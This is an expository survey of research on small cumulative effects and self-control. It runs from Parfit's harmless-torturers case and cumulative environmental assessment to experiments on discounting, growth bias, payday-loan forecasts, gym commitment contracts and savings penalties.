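Parfit argued that an act can be wrong even if nobody could notice its effects, though someone who fills in a small patch of marsh might disagree. His imaginary case is much like the self-torturer's, except that the pain falls on other people. In the "bad old days", each of a thousand torturers turned a switch a thousand times on his own victim. No single turn made a noticeable difference, but together they caused severe pain. Now each torturer presses a button that turns the switch once for every one of the thousand victims. The victims suffer as much as before, though no torturer makes anyone's pain noticeably worse. Parfit thought it absurd to conclude that none of the torturers acts wrongly.

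Parfit argued that harms and benefits can be too small to notice. In his example, a thousand people each pour a pint of water into a cart, to be shared among a thousand thirsty men. Each pint gives every man an extra thousandth of a pint, too little to notice. If thirst eased only when the man noticed, no single pint would help, and going from a tenth of a pint to a full pint would not help either. This is absurd, so either people can benefit without noticing, or a series of steps that each leave the thirst just as bad can end with it much relieved. Parfit accepted the first. He added that those who prefer the second must still judge the torturers by what they do together.

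Parfit thought it safer to rely on what people do together, because many people would excuse a torturer who acted alone and added one unnoticeable turn to a pain that had natural causes. Spiekermann (2014), in *Small Impacts and Imperceptible Effects*, reports an earlier objection by Bart Gruzalski and Michael Otsuka. Parfit's rule condemns each torturer because the victims suffer most when all the torturers act. But if one torturer's act makes no difference, 999 torturers cause as much pain as 1,000. Parfit had noticed this difficulty and said only that the rule would need a complicated qualification. Shrader-Frechette (1987) agreed with Parfit's conclusion but found his three main arguments for it "highly questionable".

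The main reply, which the philosopher Shelly Kagan gave in 2011, does not rely on group responsibility. Kagan argued that if many small acts together cause a harm, some of them must cross a threshold at which things get noticeably worse, and nobody knows in advance which ones. If a victim's pain rises noticeably at ten of the thousand turns, each press has a 1% chance of causing a tenth of the pain. Each press therefore causes an expected harm of a thousandth of the full pain per victim. Across a thousand victims, this equals the severe pain that each torturer used to inflict on one person.

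Julia Nefsky objected that there may be no threshold, since neighbouring settings may all feel alike, as they do on the self-torturer's dial. Voorhoeve and Binmore's argument that some turn of that dial must make a difference supports Kagan. *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance* (Nefsky 2023) describes a more general problem, which arises whenever enough people making a certain choice could prevent serious harm, yet one person's choice doesn't seem to matter.

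*The inefficacy objection to consequentialism* argues that even where there is a threshold, one person may have almost no chance of crossing it. In the Ithaca example, the line needs 31,250 ticket sales a year and gets 20,000. A resident who knows these figures knows that one more ticket will not save it. Kagan's calculation works for people who have no idea how close the total is to a threshold, but not for those who know it is far away.

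Many everyday harms are easier to judge than the torturers' case. Spiekermann points out that one passenger's flight from London to New York emits about a tonne of carbon dioxide and causes tens of dollars of damage. A short pleasure drive may do no measurable harm, but a year of driving does, and a driver can treat the year as one choice. Parfit's torturers each press the button only once, so none of them has a larger act to answer for, whereas smokers and savers always do because their small choices add up within one life.

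### Putting the total to a decision

Parfit hoped that people would restrain themselves once they stopped ignoring tiny effects, but he also recognised political solutions. For Kahn's problem, that means having someone decide the total. A plan can settle how much marsh a state will keep before anyone applies to build on it. A cap limits the total catch from a lake and divides it into shares, so a fisherman doesn't have to wonder whether his own restraint will achieve anything.

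Cumulative impact assessment is a weaker version of this. Before approving a project, officials add its expected effects to those of past, present and likely future projects. If a builder applied to fill the last of the 500 tracts, the officials would report a loss of half the marsh instead of 0.1%. The result depends on the baseline, and officials who measured from the marsh as they found it would still report a loss of about 0.2%. The assessment only informs the decision, which is still about one tract. An official who knows the total may reason, as the fisherman does, that refusing this one application would not save the marsh.

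Odum favoured stronger high-level agencies but expected little from them. He thought they got caught up in red tape and left decisions to lower levels by default, while politicians found it easier to rule on one tract of land than to adopt a large plan. The website Living Economics likewise argues that only governments can offer voters the big decisions, and that special interests or lack of foresight often stop governments from doing so.

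Reviews of cumulative assessment have mostly been critical. In 2002 Lourdes Cooper and William Sheate examined 50 British environmental statements and found that about half mentioned cumulative effects but far fewer analysed them. Peter Duinker and Lorne Greig concluded in 2006 that the assessments then common in Canada did more harm than good, partly because officials carried them out project by project, with the aim of getting each project approved.

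More recent evidence comes largely from the courts. In 2021 the Supreme Court of British Columbia found that the province had breached its treaty obligations to the Blueberry River First Nations by approving industrial projects one after another without an adequate way to deal with their combined effects. A 2023 agreement limited how much new land the oil and gas industry could disturb there each year. The United States has moved the other way. In 2025 the White House's environmental council withdrew its rules on environmental reviews, including those on cumulative effects. The US Supreme Court ruled the same year that officials who approved a new railway in Utah did not have to assess the oil drilling and refining it might encourage, because those were separate projects.

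## Do people fail to see the total, or see it and choose otherwise?

Unlike an official who rules on one tract of marsh, savers and smokers have good reason to care about the total. Researchers can therefore test the explanations by showing savers and smokers the total and seeing what they do, because the explanations predict different results.

| Explanation | What people should do when they see the total |
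|---|---|
| Misjudged growth | Change their behaviour, especially if their forecast was far out |
| Present bias | Agree with the figure, plan to change, and mostly put it off |
| Melioration or narrow bracketing | Change if they believe the figure and can decide the whole series at once |
| Blurred forecasts | Choose more patiently, because the future is clearer |
| Habits chosen with open eyes | Carry on, because they already knew |

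A worker who sees a pension projection and does nothing fits two of these rows, because they may be content with a small pension or may mean to act next month. To tell which, researchers also need to know how well the worker understands growth and how strongly they favour the present.

### Money that shrinks without any wait

In money experiments, people discount the first months of a wait steeply and later years much less. Economists have mostly attributed this to how people feel about waiting, but it might only show that delayed sums are hard to value. Enke, Graeber and Oprea tested this in *Complexity and Time* (2024; journal version 2025) by removing the wait and keeping the arithmetic.

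In the ordinary task, a participant compared, say, $50 in 12 months with a list of smaller sums today. The point where they switched from one option to the other showed what the delayed $50 was worth to them. The researchers then built an "atemporal mirror" of each question, in which the participant valued $50 "shrunk" 12 times, by 4% each time, and received any winnings immediately. The correct value is $50 × 0.96¹², or $30.64. Impatience cannot affect the answer because nobody has to wait.

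Five hundred people did both tasks in random order, with 18 questions in each. Those who started with the mirrors did not know that questions about waiting would follow. To compare average answers, the researchers used only the task each person did first. People had a chance to win real money in the mirror task, while the delayed payments were hypothetical, which allowed waits of up to seven years.

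Enke and colleagues converted every answer into a yearly discount, the share of its value that a sum seems to lose for each year of waiting. Valuing $50 in three months at $45 implies a discount of 34% a year, while valuing $50 in seven years at $20 implies only 12%. In the waiting task, the yearly discount fell by 5.6 percentage points for each extra year of delay. In the mirrors, which involved no waiting, the correct discount was always 39% per 12 steps, but the discount in people's answers fell by 4.8 points for every extra 12 steps, 86% as much as in the waiting task.

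People undervalued money that shrank a few times and greatly overvalued money that shrank many times. After 84 reductions of 4%, $50 is worth only $1.62. Adding up the percentages would not explain the overvaluation, because 25 reductions of 4% would then leave nothing. People seem instead to have responded too weakly to the number of reductions, so that 84 did not feel very different from 24.

Each person's answers to matching questions in the two tasks were also correlated, at 0.34 after the researchers controlled for the length of the wait. If everyone had done the mirrors correctly, the mirror answers would have carried no information about patience. Enke and colleagues note that the correlation is about as high as the one between the same person's answers to identical waiting questions several months apart. It still leaves almost nine-tenths of the variation unexplained, and part of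 the correlation could come from habits such as switching near the middle of any list.

The researchers then fitted the β and δ model to the mirror answers, as economists do with real delays. They recovered the true δ of 0.96, but also got a β of 0.85, which most economists would read as strong evidence of present bias. This apparent bias came entirely from errors in valuing sums available immediately.

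This is hard to reconcile with Gabaix and Laibson's idea that people discount because they see the future unclearly, since the mirror tasks involve no delay. Enke and colleagues think people have a more general difficulty combining an amount with a number of steps.

### Doubt, inconsistency and complicated descriptions

If the pattern comes from errors, it should be strongest among people who are unsure of their answers. In a second experiment, 645 people used lists to value hypothetical delayed payments. After each list, they said how certain they were that the delayed payment was worth the amount they had indicated. Enke and colleagues call this doubt cognitive uncertainty. They also repeated two lists to see whether people gave the same answers.

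People expressed some doubt about 75% of their decisions, and when they saw the same list again, they gave a different answer 60% of the time. The yearly discount for a one-month wait was 4.5 times as large as for a seven-year wait when people had doubts, but only twice as large when they had none. In decisions where people had no doubts and answered consistently, the discount fell with longer waits only 10% as strongly as in the rest. The researchers take this to mean that errors cause at least 90% of the fall.

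That estimate assumes that confident and doubtful people would otherwise discount in the same way, which the experiment could not check. But the pattern also appeared with real rewards, when another 500 people chose between food-delivery vouchers usable at different dates up to a year ahead. The doubtful ones again responded less to the length of the wait.

To make the task harder, the researchers gave 302 people awkward descriptions. One group saw $40 as "(4\*8/2)+(8\*9/2)-12", while the other saw dates in a similar form. Both groups had 25 seconds for each list. Average doubt rose from 21.7% to 35.2%, and people's discounting became more hyperbolic. The experiment cannot separate the effect of the awkward descriptions from that of the time limit, but both make it harder to work out an answer, and neither changes what people want.

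People are often more impatient over a long wait if they decide about it in parts. Someone might value $50 in a year at $35 today, but take off 20% for each half-year when considering the two halves separately, which brings the value to $32. The effect appeared only among people who were unsure of their answers, and it was just as strong in the mirrors, so dividing a long wait into shorter ones seems to add errors.

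Spreading a cost over many dates can have a similar effect. Markus Dertwinkel-Kalt and colleagues reported in 2022 that people give too much weight to benefits that arrive all at once, compared with costs spread over many dates. This bias made participants 22.4% more willing to work than ordinary discounting would explain. Deer, Ellingsrud and colleagues (2023) recomputed the main results from the original data and confirmed them in *Replication Report*.

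### The present bias that remains

Enke and colleagues do not conclude that present bias is an illusion. They compared a choice between money now and money in six months with a choice between money in six months and money in a year. The wait is six months in both, so misjudging its length should distort both answers equally. If people are more impatient when the first payment is immediate, the likely cause is that they give extra weight to money they can have now.

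People were slightly less impatient when both payments were delayed. The delay lowered the yearly discount by 4.2 points in the first experiment, 3.1 in the second and 4.1 with vouchers. In the mirrors, the equivalent change raised it by 3.8 points, so valuation errors cannot explain the effect and may even hide part of it. The effect was no larger among people with more doubt or when the descriptions were complicated.

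Experiments that delay both payments equally can therefore still isolate present bias. In these experiments, people show much less present bias over money than the shape of their discounting suggests. This fits the pooled estimate of 0.938 for money better than the 0.85 from the mirrors.

Researchers have found stronger present bias for effort than for money, and this bias is harder to explain as an error. When Augenblick and colleagues asked people to divide their work a second time, the gap between the two dates was the same as before, so difficulty reasoning about its length should not make people change their plans. Enke and colleagues suspect that errors also distort choices about consumption, but their experiments on delays covered only money and vouchers.

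### The dispute over mirrors and confidence

Ryan Oprea, one of the three researchers, had already used mirrors to study gambling. Participants valued a 10% chance of $25 and its mirror, a certain payment of 10% of $25, which is $2.50. They made similar errors with both, which suggested that familiar oddities in how people treat risk come from the difficulty of the problem.

In *Decisions Under Risk Are Decisions Under Complexity: Comment*, Banki and colleagues (2025) traced the match between how people valued gambles and mirrors to the 75% of participants who made mistakes on comprehension questions. The other 25% mostly valued the mirrors correctly but still showed the usual oddities with real gambles. Oprea replied that some of the criticisms refuted claims he had not made and that his argument did not rely on.

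Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, tested riskless mirrors and confidence as ways to detect mistakes, in experiments with more than 4,000 people and 74,000 decisions about gambles. Judging by the mirrors, people's caution over small gambles was a mistake, but judging by low confidence, the mistake was a lack of caution. Some people thought that the mirrors involved risk, and once the researchers dealt with this confusion, most of the similarity between choices about mirrors and choices about gambles disappeared. Low confidence often meant only that a gamble might turn out badly or that the two options were almost equally good.

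Enke and Graeber (2026), in *A Note on “When Are Decisions Improvable?”*, responded to a draft of that paper by repeating its survey with 206 people. When people said their doubt came mainly from not knowing what they would get, 74% of the time they meant that this made it hard to tell which option was best. They conceded that low confidence does not always mean a mistake, and that in some tasks the confident people are wrong and the doubtful ones right. But they kept their conclusion about discounting because four kinds of evidence agreed: the mirrors, doubt, inconsistent answers and the complicated descriptions.

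The last two do not depend on the methods in dispute, and the critics' experiments were about gambles. "10% of $25" is easy to mistake for a gamble, but "$50 shrunk 12 times" is harder to mistake for a wait, and the instructions repeatedly said that payment was immediate. Still, some participants may have misunderstood the shrinking itself. A new experiment with delay mirrors, limited to people who had demonstrated that they understood the task, would show how much of the pattern comes from careless reading. Even so, careless reading is one way people fail to see a total.

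### Both biases in the same savers

Laboratory evidence shows that people make both kinds of error, but it does not show how much either matters for a pension. In *Predicting Retirement Savings Using Survey Measures of Exponential-Growth Bias and Present Bias*, Goda, Levy and colleagues (2018) measured both in 2,315 Americans and weighted the sample to match the national population. They asked each person five questions, paying for accuracy, to measure α, which describes how well a person perceives compound growth.

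The estimate of β comes from people's hypothetical choices between $100 today and a larger sum in 12 months, and between $120 in 12 months and a larger sum in 24. Someone who would need $168 to give up the $120 discounts one future year by a factor of 120/168, or about 0.714. If the same person would need $160 to give up $100 today, β is 100/(0.714 × 160), or about 0.88. Enke and colleagues consider this kind of comparison sound because both waits last a year.

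About a third of the sample ignored compounding almost entirely. The average β, which measures present bias, was 1.02, so the group as a whole was not present-biased, but 57% of individuals were. The correlation between β and α, which measures how accurately people perceive compound growth, was −0.04, so knowing that someone has one problem barely helps predict whether they have the other.

Perception of growth and present bias both predicted retirement savings, and more strongly with age. Goda and colleagues compared people with the same income, education, financial literacy and test scores. At 65, people one standard deviation better at perceiving growth had about $20,000 more in retirement savings, and people one standard deviation less present-biased had about $19,000 more. People in their sixties had about $187,000 on average. At a 5% return, saving an extra $13 a month from age 25 would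 produce a $20,000 gap by 65.

The evidence for growth bias is less consistent than the evidence for present bias. When Goda and colleagues analysed proportional differences in savings instead of dollar amounts, growth bias (α) no longer reliably predicted savings in their main analysis, while present bias (β) did. Growth bias seems to matter mostly among people with higher incomes, who have more to invest. Neither bias predicted whether a person had any retirement savings.

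These are correlations, so savings might also affect the biases. People with a large account have more reason to learn how it grows. Goda and colleagues argue against this because α hardly varies with income, but people can learn from an account balance without having a high income. They also found similar results after controlling for occupation and pension plan and, for about half of the sample, health and credit scores.

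It is harder to say how growth bias would lower savings. People with a low α did not pay less into their employer's plan, where one would expect the bias to show. They were somewhat more likely to take out payday loans, which fits with underestimating how debt grows. People with a higher β, meaning less present bias, contributed more to the plan but were also more likely to use payday loans, which the theory does not predict.

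Goda and colleagues estimate that removing the two biases would raise retirement savings by about 12%, if both relationships are causal. An earlier version, *The Role of Time Preferences and Exponential-Growth Bias in Retirement Savings* (Goda, Levy and colleagues, 2015), put the figure as high as 70% after correcting for how imprecisely short surveys measure the biases. Some correction is warranted, since people who answered the growth questions twice gave answers with a correlation of only 0.21. But a correction that multiplies the estimate by almost six depends heavily on its assumptions. It is safer to say that if the biases affect savings at all, they account for at least a modest part of the differences.

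The distinction matters because a remedy for one bias can make the other worse. Committing to a plan early helps a present-biased person, but it would preserve the mistake of someone who underestimates growth, whose forecasts are worst when the horizon is longest.

### Trials that show savers the total

In *Do Income Projections Affect Retirement Saving?*, Goda, Manchester and Sojourner (2013) tested how information affects actual deposits in a trial with nearly 17,000 University of Minnesota employees. They randomly assigned whole departments to four groups. The first received nothing. The second received a brochure with general information about retirement and steps for joining an optional savings plan or changing contributions. The third also saw how much extra contributions would add to their balance at retirement, given their age. The fourth also saw how much extra retirement income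 that money would provide.

| Group | Average rise in yearly saving, compared with the first group |
|---|---|
| General information | $36 |
| Information and projected balance | $60 |
| Information, projected balance and projected income | $85 |

Only the $85 effect was statistically distinguishable from zero. Over the six months after the mailing, 5.3% of the group that saw projected income changed their contributions, compared with 4.1% of the group that received nothing, so the brochure led about one more employee in eighty to make a change. Among employees who changed their contributions, those in the income group raised theirs by about $1,150 a year more than those who received nothing. That comparison is less reliable, because the people who responded to the brochure may differ from those who acted without it.

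The trial cannot show that the projections themselves caused the effect, because the groups that saw them did not differ reliably from the group that saw only general information and the sign-up steps. Projections may help, but so may being told which form to fill in, which would help a procrastinator as much as someone who had misjudged growth. An earlier paper on the trial, *What Will My Account Really Be Worth?* (Goda, Manchester and Sojourner, 2012), also found that the assumptions behind the projections affected how much people saved, so people were responding partly to the particular figures they saw.

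A follow-up survey helps explain why so few people acted. The full brochure had less effect on people who had difficulty paying their bills, preferred to live for today or tended to procrastinate, and more effect on people who were good at following through. Financial literacy and cognitive ability made little difference. If ignorance had been the main obstacle, one would expect the least knowledgeable people to respond most. Only 22% of employees answered the survey, and the brochures had a larger effect on them than on other employees, so this evidence is only suggestive.

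The university's employees were also unusually well educated and already had generous pensions. The university contributed 13% of pay for faculty and administrative staff. Many employees may have had little need to save more. People with no other pension might respond more strongly, or be less able to afford to save more.

In a field experiment in China, Changcheng Song taught people the benefits of compound interest instead of giving them projections. Goda, Levy and colleagues treat this experiment and the Minnesota trial as evidence that information can raise retirement saving. The two trials test different things, because an employee can use a projection without understanding it, while someone who has learned how interest compounds can apply the lesson to a loan or a later pension decision.

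### How much information can correct

The average effect in Minnesota was small, but it could matter if it lasted. An extra $85 a year for 40 years, at a 5% return, comes to about $10,300, which is about half the savings gap that Goda, Levy and colleagues associate with one standard deviation of growth bias. But the Minnesota researchers followed contributions for only six months, and employees who raise them may lower them again after a job change or a bad year.

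Information seems to change what people think more easily than what they do. In McKenzie and Liersch's experiment, seeing a projected balance instead of the current one raised the share of employees who became more interested in saving by 14 percentage points. In Minnesota, the full brochure raised the share who changed their contributions by only 1.2 points. The groups and questions differed, but present bias would produce such a gap. Even in a simple task, a full explanation may not be enough. Only three of Herrnstein's 12 fully instructed participants came close to the best strategy.

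Information probably helps most when people know that they might be wrong. Enke and Graeber (2021) found that people who worried about making mistakes were twice as likely to follow expert advice to be more patient. But many people who ignore compounding are sure of their answers, so they have no reason to look for advice.

Researchers running a better trial would first measure each worker's α and β. They would then show a projection to a random half of the workers and, independently, offer a random half an increase in contributions that starts next year instead of this month. If misjudged growth is the main problem, the projection should have the most effect on people with a low α, whenever the increase starts. If present bias is the main problem, people with a low β should mostly turn down an increase that starts now and accept one that starts next year, with or without a projection. Workers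 who understand the projection and still turn down an increase that starts next year are the most likely to want a small pension.

In an experiment with hypothetical saving choices, the 2015 version of the Goda study randomly assigned people to interventions against each bias, and those with more bias responded more. Participants gave nothing up by saying they would save more, so the same test with real contributions over several years would be much stronger evidence.

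## Do people foresee their own later choices?

A worker who turns down a higher pension contribution this month but plans to start one next year is predicting their own behaviour. If they doubt the plan will hold, they can sign up now or get someone to hold them to it. Correctly calculating that $1,000 a year grows to $199,600 in 40 years is little use if they wrongly trust the plan and make only half the deposits.

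Naive people expect to keep their plans, and sophisticated people know that they may not. Most people probably fall somewhere in between, so economists estimate two numbers for each person. One is β, the person's actual present bias. The other is the β that the person expects to have later, which economists write as β̃ (beta-tilde). The share of the bias that the person foresees is

(1 − β̃) / (1 − β)

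Someone whose β is 0.8 and who expects it to be 0.9 foresees half of the bias. A fully naive person foresees none of it, and a fully sophisticated person foresees all of it. Researchers estimate actual and expected β by asking people what they expect to do, watching what they do, and finding out how much they would pay to make themselves behave differently.

### Payday borrowers in Indiana

A payday loan is a small loan due on the borrower's next payday. A typical one costs $15 for every $100 borrowed over two weeks, an annual rate of 391%, and most borrowers soon take out another. Critics say borrowers get trapped because they don't expect to borrow again. Allcott, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Are High-Interest Loans Predatory?*, tested this claim in 41 shops of a large lender in Indiana. They asked 1,205 customers who were taking out a loan how likely they were to take another within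 eight weeks, then checked the state's loan records.

Borrowers in a study by Allcott and colleagues put their chances of borrowing again at 70% on average, and 74% of those offered no reward for staying out of debt did borrow again. The researchers had also told 103 economists, regulators and other specialists that about 70% of borrowers would borrow again, and asked them to guess the borrowers' own forecast. The specialists guessed only 40%. Their guess would have been closer for borrowers with three or fewer loans in the past six months, who underestimated their chances by 20 percentage points.

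The borrowers were unhappy with the borrowing they foresaw. Allcott and colleagues offered them $100, payable in about 12 weeks, if they took no payday loan for the next eight, and found out what guaranteed payment they would accept instead. On average, the borrowers expected the offer to cut their chance of borrowing from 70% to 50%. Suppose 100 people with these expectations had no wish to change their later choices. Thirty would not have borrowed anyway, so they gain the full $100. Fifty borrow despite the offer and gain nothing. The other 20 give up a loan worth between $0 and $100 to them, so they gain about $50 each. The offer is therefore worth about $40 per person to this group.

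The borrowers valued the offer of a $100 reward for avoiding payday debt at $52. Their other choices showed that they disliked risk, which should have pushed the figure below $40, since they might not earn the reward. They probably valued it more highly because they wanted to borrow less in the future and were willing to pay for an incentive to do so. In the same survey, 54% said they would "very much" like extra motivation to avoid payday debt.

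These borrowers predicted their own behavior well only in familiar conditions. The $100 offer cut borrowing by about 4 percentage points, although they had predicted 20, and experienced borrowers misjudged its effect as badly as new ones. Some may have forgotten about the offer. Recipients had claimed 76% of the $10 gift cards they got for taking the survey, but they claimed only 44% of the $100 cards.

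O'Donoghue and Rabin's proof that slight naivety can lead to endless delay assumes that people know the costs in advance. Allcott and colleagues let the cost of repaying a loan vary unpredictably, so even a slightly naive borrower repays on a payday when repaying is easy. Borrowers then lose a lot only if their naivety is both large and lasting. In their model, banning payday loans makes borrowers worse off, because borrowers mostly foresee what borrowing will lead to. A limit on repeat borrowing helps in some versions of the model, because it pushes people to repay as quickly as they had wanted to.

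The sample was a small fraction of the 13,191 customers who borrowed on the survey days, though it resembled the rest in income, credit score and loan size. It also excluded people who avoid payday loans because they know what would happen if they borrowed.

### Gym visits and tedious work

Gym members are much worse at predicting their own behavior. Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2019), in *Who Chooses Commitment?*, asked 1,248 members of a gym in the American Midwest how often they would go over the next four weeks. Without any payment, members expected 11.5 visits and made 7.2. They had averaged 6.9 visits in the previous four weeks, which would have been a far better forecast. With a payment of $7 a visit, they expected 17.7 and made 13.3.

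The members were also partly aware of their problem. Carrera and colleagues found that members would pay more for small attendance rewards than they expected to earn from them, which implies that they valued each extra future visit at between $1.78 and $3.00. A saver who fell short by the same proportion as the gym members, with the missed deposits spread evenly over 40 years, would end with about $125,000 instead of $199,600.

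In Augenblick and Rabin (2019), *An Experiment on Time Preference and Misprediction in Unpleasant Tasks*, 100 people chose over seven weeks how much tedious transcription to do at various wages, immediately or on later dates. They chose 10–12% less work for the present than for any future date. They also predicted what they would choose when the later dates arrived, but mostly failed to account for this bias, understanding 9–18% of it according to the abstract on Rabin's website. People who had just finished a batch of work chose 4–12% less than people about to start one, so their plans also depended on how tired they were when choosing.

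The table compares the three studies. The shares for loans and gym visits are calculated from the average estimates, and the expected β for transcription is calculated from the reported share.

| Setting | Actual β | Expected β (β̃) | Share of present bias foreseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payday loans | 0.74–0.83 | 0.76–0.87 | About 76–92% |
| Gym visits | 0.55 | 0.84 | About 36% |
| Transcription | 0.83 | 0.97–0.98 | 9–18% |

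Allcott and colleagues suggest that borrowers predict their own later choices better than gym members do because the stakes are high, the feedback is clear and they have had many chances to learn. Gym members get less clear feedback because they receive no bill for the visits they miss. The comparison is rough, since the studies used different methods and different kinds of people, and optimism about free time could account for some of the missed visits.

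### Confidence in one's own arithmetic

People can misjudge their skill as well as their willpower. In a laboratory experiment on exponential growth bias, Levy and Tasoff found that people overestimated how well they would answer questions about compound growth, with or without a spreadsheet, and so wanted too little help. This overconfidence may be why calculators and advisers, which are cheap and easy to find, have not eliminated the bias.

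This kind of overconfidence should be easier to correct than naivety about present bias, because one clear demonstration can prove a saver wrong about the sum, but nobody can show the saver today what they will do next March.

### Forgetting unwelcome news

Some over-optimism may come from memory. Cordes, Friedrichsen and Schudy (2024), in *Motivated Procrastination*, propose that people let themselves forget unwelcome information because they enjoy expecting an easy future. They would then put off work because they underestimate how much there is, even without present bias. *Management Science* published the experiment in September 2026, according to Salvador (2026) in *People may put off work after forgetting how demanding it will be*.

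The experiment recruited 367 participants from student pools in Munich and Berlin and ran in three online sessions two weeks apart. To be paid, participants had to finish a dull transcription task by the end of the last session. Everyone had at least 40 sequences of numbers to transcribe, plus 8 to 80 more. The researchers assigned the extra number at random and kept it secret. At the end of the first session, each participant received a hint about whether their workload was high or low.

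Two weeks later, the researchers reminded some participants of the hint and then asked everyone how likely it was that they had a light workload. Among people who had received bad news, the average answer was 41% with a reminder and 51% without one, so those without a reminder answered much as if they had never had the hint. After good news, the averages were almost the same, 58% with a reminder and 57% without. Ordinary forgetting should have pulled the answers of those without a reminder down towards 50% after good news too.

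Participants then got an unexpected chance to do up to 40 sequences straight away, and on average they did about 30. Cordes and colleagues estimate that every 10 points of extra optimism led people to do 2.3 fewer sequences (7%) and made them 18% less likely to do all 40. The estimate assumes that the reminder and the hint affected work only by changing what people believed about the workload, but a reminder might also have made the task feel more pressing. People delayed only a modest amount of work, but the news was just two weeks old and came from a stranger's random draw. They may have more reason to forget a doctor's warning or a disappointing pension statement.

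If Cordes and colleagues are right, some people who look naive benefit from their mistake because they spend two weeks feeling better about the work to come. The researchers point out that such people may not want to be tied to an early start, and might be worse off by their own standards if they were. This makes it harder to interpret a refusal to commit.

### Paying to lose options

A commitment device is an arrangement by which people restrict or penalise their own future choices. A saver might open an account that locks the money until a certain date, or agree to lose money for every missed deposit. Weaker devices, such as an account labelled "holiday", impose no penalty except embarrassment.

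Such devices are a useful test because only some explanations for poor long-run results predict that people will want them. A person who expects to follow their plans gains nothing from a locked account, since they can save the same amount in an ordinary one and still reach the money in an emergency. The same is true of people with blurred forecasts and of rational addicts. A person who pays for a restriction seems to expect to behave badly without it.

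In the best-known field test, reported by Nava Ashraf, Dean Karlan and Wesley Yin in 2006, a bank in the Philippines offered 710 randomly chosen current and former clients a savings account that blocked withdrawals until they reached a date or an amount they had chosen. The account paid no extra interest, but 202 of the 710 (28%) opened one. After a year, the average balance in the whole group that received the offer had grown by 81 percentage points more than in a comparison group. Women whose answers in an earlier survey suggested present bias were more likely to open the account, as the theory predicts.

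This is good evidence that some people understand their own weakness and act on it. It is less informative about the 72% who declined. They may have been naive, had no trouble saving, or worried about needing the money. Some who accepted may have wanted to keep the money from relatives, in which case their choice is little evidence of how well they knew themselves.

### People who commit in both directions

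Carrera and colleagues tested at a gym whether demand for commitment measures self-knowledge. Members chose between $80 for certain and $80 only if they visited at least a set number of times in four weeks. The conditional $80 can never pay more than the certain $80, so the only reason to choose it is the pressure it puts on the member to go. Still, 64% of members chose it for a target of 8 visits, 49% for 12 and 32% for 16.

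Then the researchers offered the reverse, a choice between $80 for certain and $80 only if the member went *fewer* than 8, 12 or 16 times. Hardly any gym member should want to risk $80 for pressure to exercise less, but between 27% and 34% chose the conditional $80. Carrera and colleagues report that about half of those who committed to going more often also committed to going less often.

Inattention doesn't seem to be the reason. Nearly all the members passed the attention checks, 95% correctly answered two questions on percentages and division, and further tests showed that people hadn't simply misread the contracts. Carrera and colleagues think that many people had only a rough sense of what a conditional payment was worth to them, and that some may have felt they ought to accept a challenge. Those who took the contracts to go more often were hardly more present-biased, or more aware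 of it, than those who didn't.

Showing gym members their past attendance changed nothing. When the researchers added that members of this gym tended to overestimate their visits, forecasts became more realistic, and the share of present bias that members foresaw rose from 30% to 49%. But fewer of them then wanted the contracts that committed them to go more often. This makes sense if the future is uncertain, because people who know they may well miss the target also know they may well lose the $80. High demand for a penalty can therefore be a sign of overconfidence.

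A 12-visit gym contract raised attendance by about 3.5 visits among people who had wanted one and by 4.0 among those who hadn't, so the people who chose it were not the ones it helped most. But 35% of those who wanted the contract missed the target, which cost them $80 each, or an average of $28 across everyone who chose it. To make up for that, each extra visit would have had to be worth about $8. Carrera and colleagues estimated the average internality, the later benefit of a visit that present-biased members ignore when deciding whether to go, at only $4.39. They also found that the contracts encouraged people to put off their visits and then rush to fit them in at the end. A plain payment per visit would have produced the same extra exercise more efficiently.

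The members were better educated than most people and risked money that the researchers had given them. Results might differ when people stake their own savings. In some other experiments where they do, fewer people take up the offer.

### Penalties too weak to hold

Even people who know they need a penalty may choose one that is too small. Suppose each deposit takes a sacrifice of 10 units today and brings a later benefit of 12. A saver with β = 0.7 values the benefit at 8.4 today, so they skip the deposit unless the penalty for skipping is more than 1.6. If they believe their β is 0.8, they expect to value the benefit at 9.6, and any penalty above 0.4 seems enough. If they then choose a penalty of 1, they skip the deposits anyway and pay the penalty every time. This saver foresees two-thirds of their bias but ends up worse off than a fully naive saver, who would set no penalty and lose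 only the benefits.

Many people seem to have misjudged their own later choices in a field experiment by John (2020), *When Commitment Fails*. A bank offered randomly chosen people on low incomes an account with regular instalments, and let them design their own savings plan and choose the penalty for breaking it. The offer increased average savings considerably, but 55% of the clients defaulted and lost money. John suggests that the penalties they chose were too weak to overcome their self-control problems, though some defaults may have had other causes, such as a lost job. Despite the large average gain, many clients may have been better off with an ordinary account.

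Self-imposed deadlines used to be another standard example, but the 2002 results behind it are best set aside. That year, Dan Ariely and Klaus Wertenbroch reported that people did better on a set of tasks when someone else gave each task its own deadline than when they chose their own deadlines or had a single one at the end. *Replication of “Procrastination, Deadlines, and Performance”* (2026) did not reproduce this result. In *Artificial Deadlines (Part 1)*, on the research blog Data Colada, Uri, Joe and Leif (2026) reported evidence of fraud in the original data. They reached similar conclusions about the paper's classroom study in *Artificial Deadlines (Part 2)*. They add that, to the best of their knowledge, Wertenbroch never had access to the data.

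### Whether experience teaches people about themselves

Payday borrowers are the most encouraging case. For each additional loan they had taken in the previous six months, their forecasts of their own borrowing were about 2.7 points less optimistic. This held when Allcott and colleagues compared people with similar incomes, credit scores and loans, but they did not assign experience at random, so frequent borrowers may differ in other ways. More worryingly, experienced borrowers' forecasts were more accurate mainly because they expected to borrow more, and hardly because they borrowed less.

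In a laboratory work task in *Learning about One's Self* (Le Yaouanq and Schwardmann, 2022), participants got better at predicting their own later choices as they saw what they had done. But they knew exactly how much work they faced. Cordes and colleagues suspect that people learn more slowly when the workload is uncertain, as it usually is outside the laboratory, because they can blame a delay on the task and keep hoping that the next one will be short. In *Why Do We Procrastinate?* (Breig and colleagues, 2023), people received feedback about their own past delays. According to Cordes and colleagues, the study found signs of both present bias and mistaken beliefs.

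Learning from experience also requires people to remember it. In a classroom experiment, Bakó, Ertl and Kiss (2026), in *Remembering past present biases*, found that present-biased university students recalled fewer of their earlier choices than time-consistent students did. The students may also have remembered those choices as more virtuous than they were. If so, the people with the most to learn from their past choices remember them least accurately. McGranaghan, O'Donoghue and Sprenger (2026), in *Forward and Backward Naivete in Unpleasant Tasks*, have registered an experiment to test whether people can recognise present bias in their own past behaviour.

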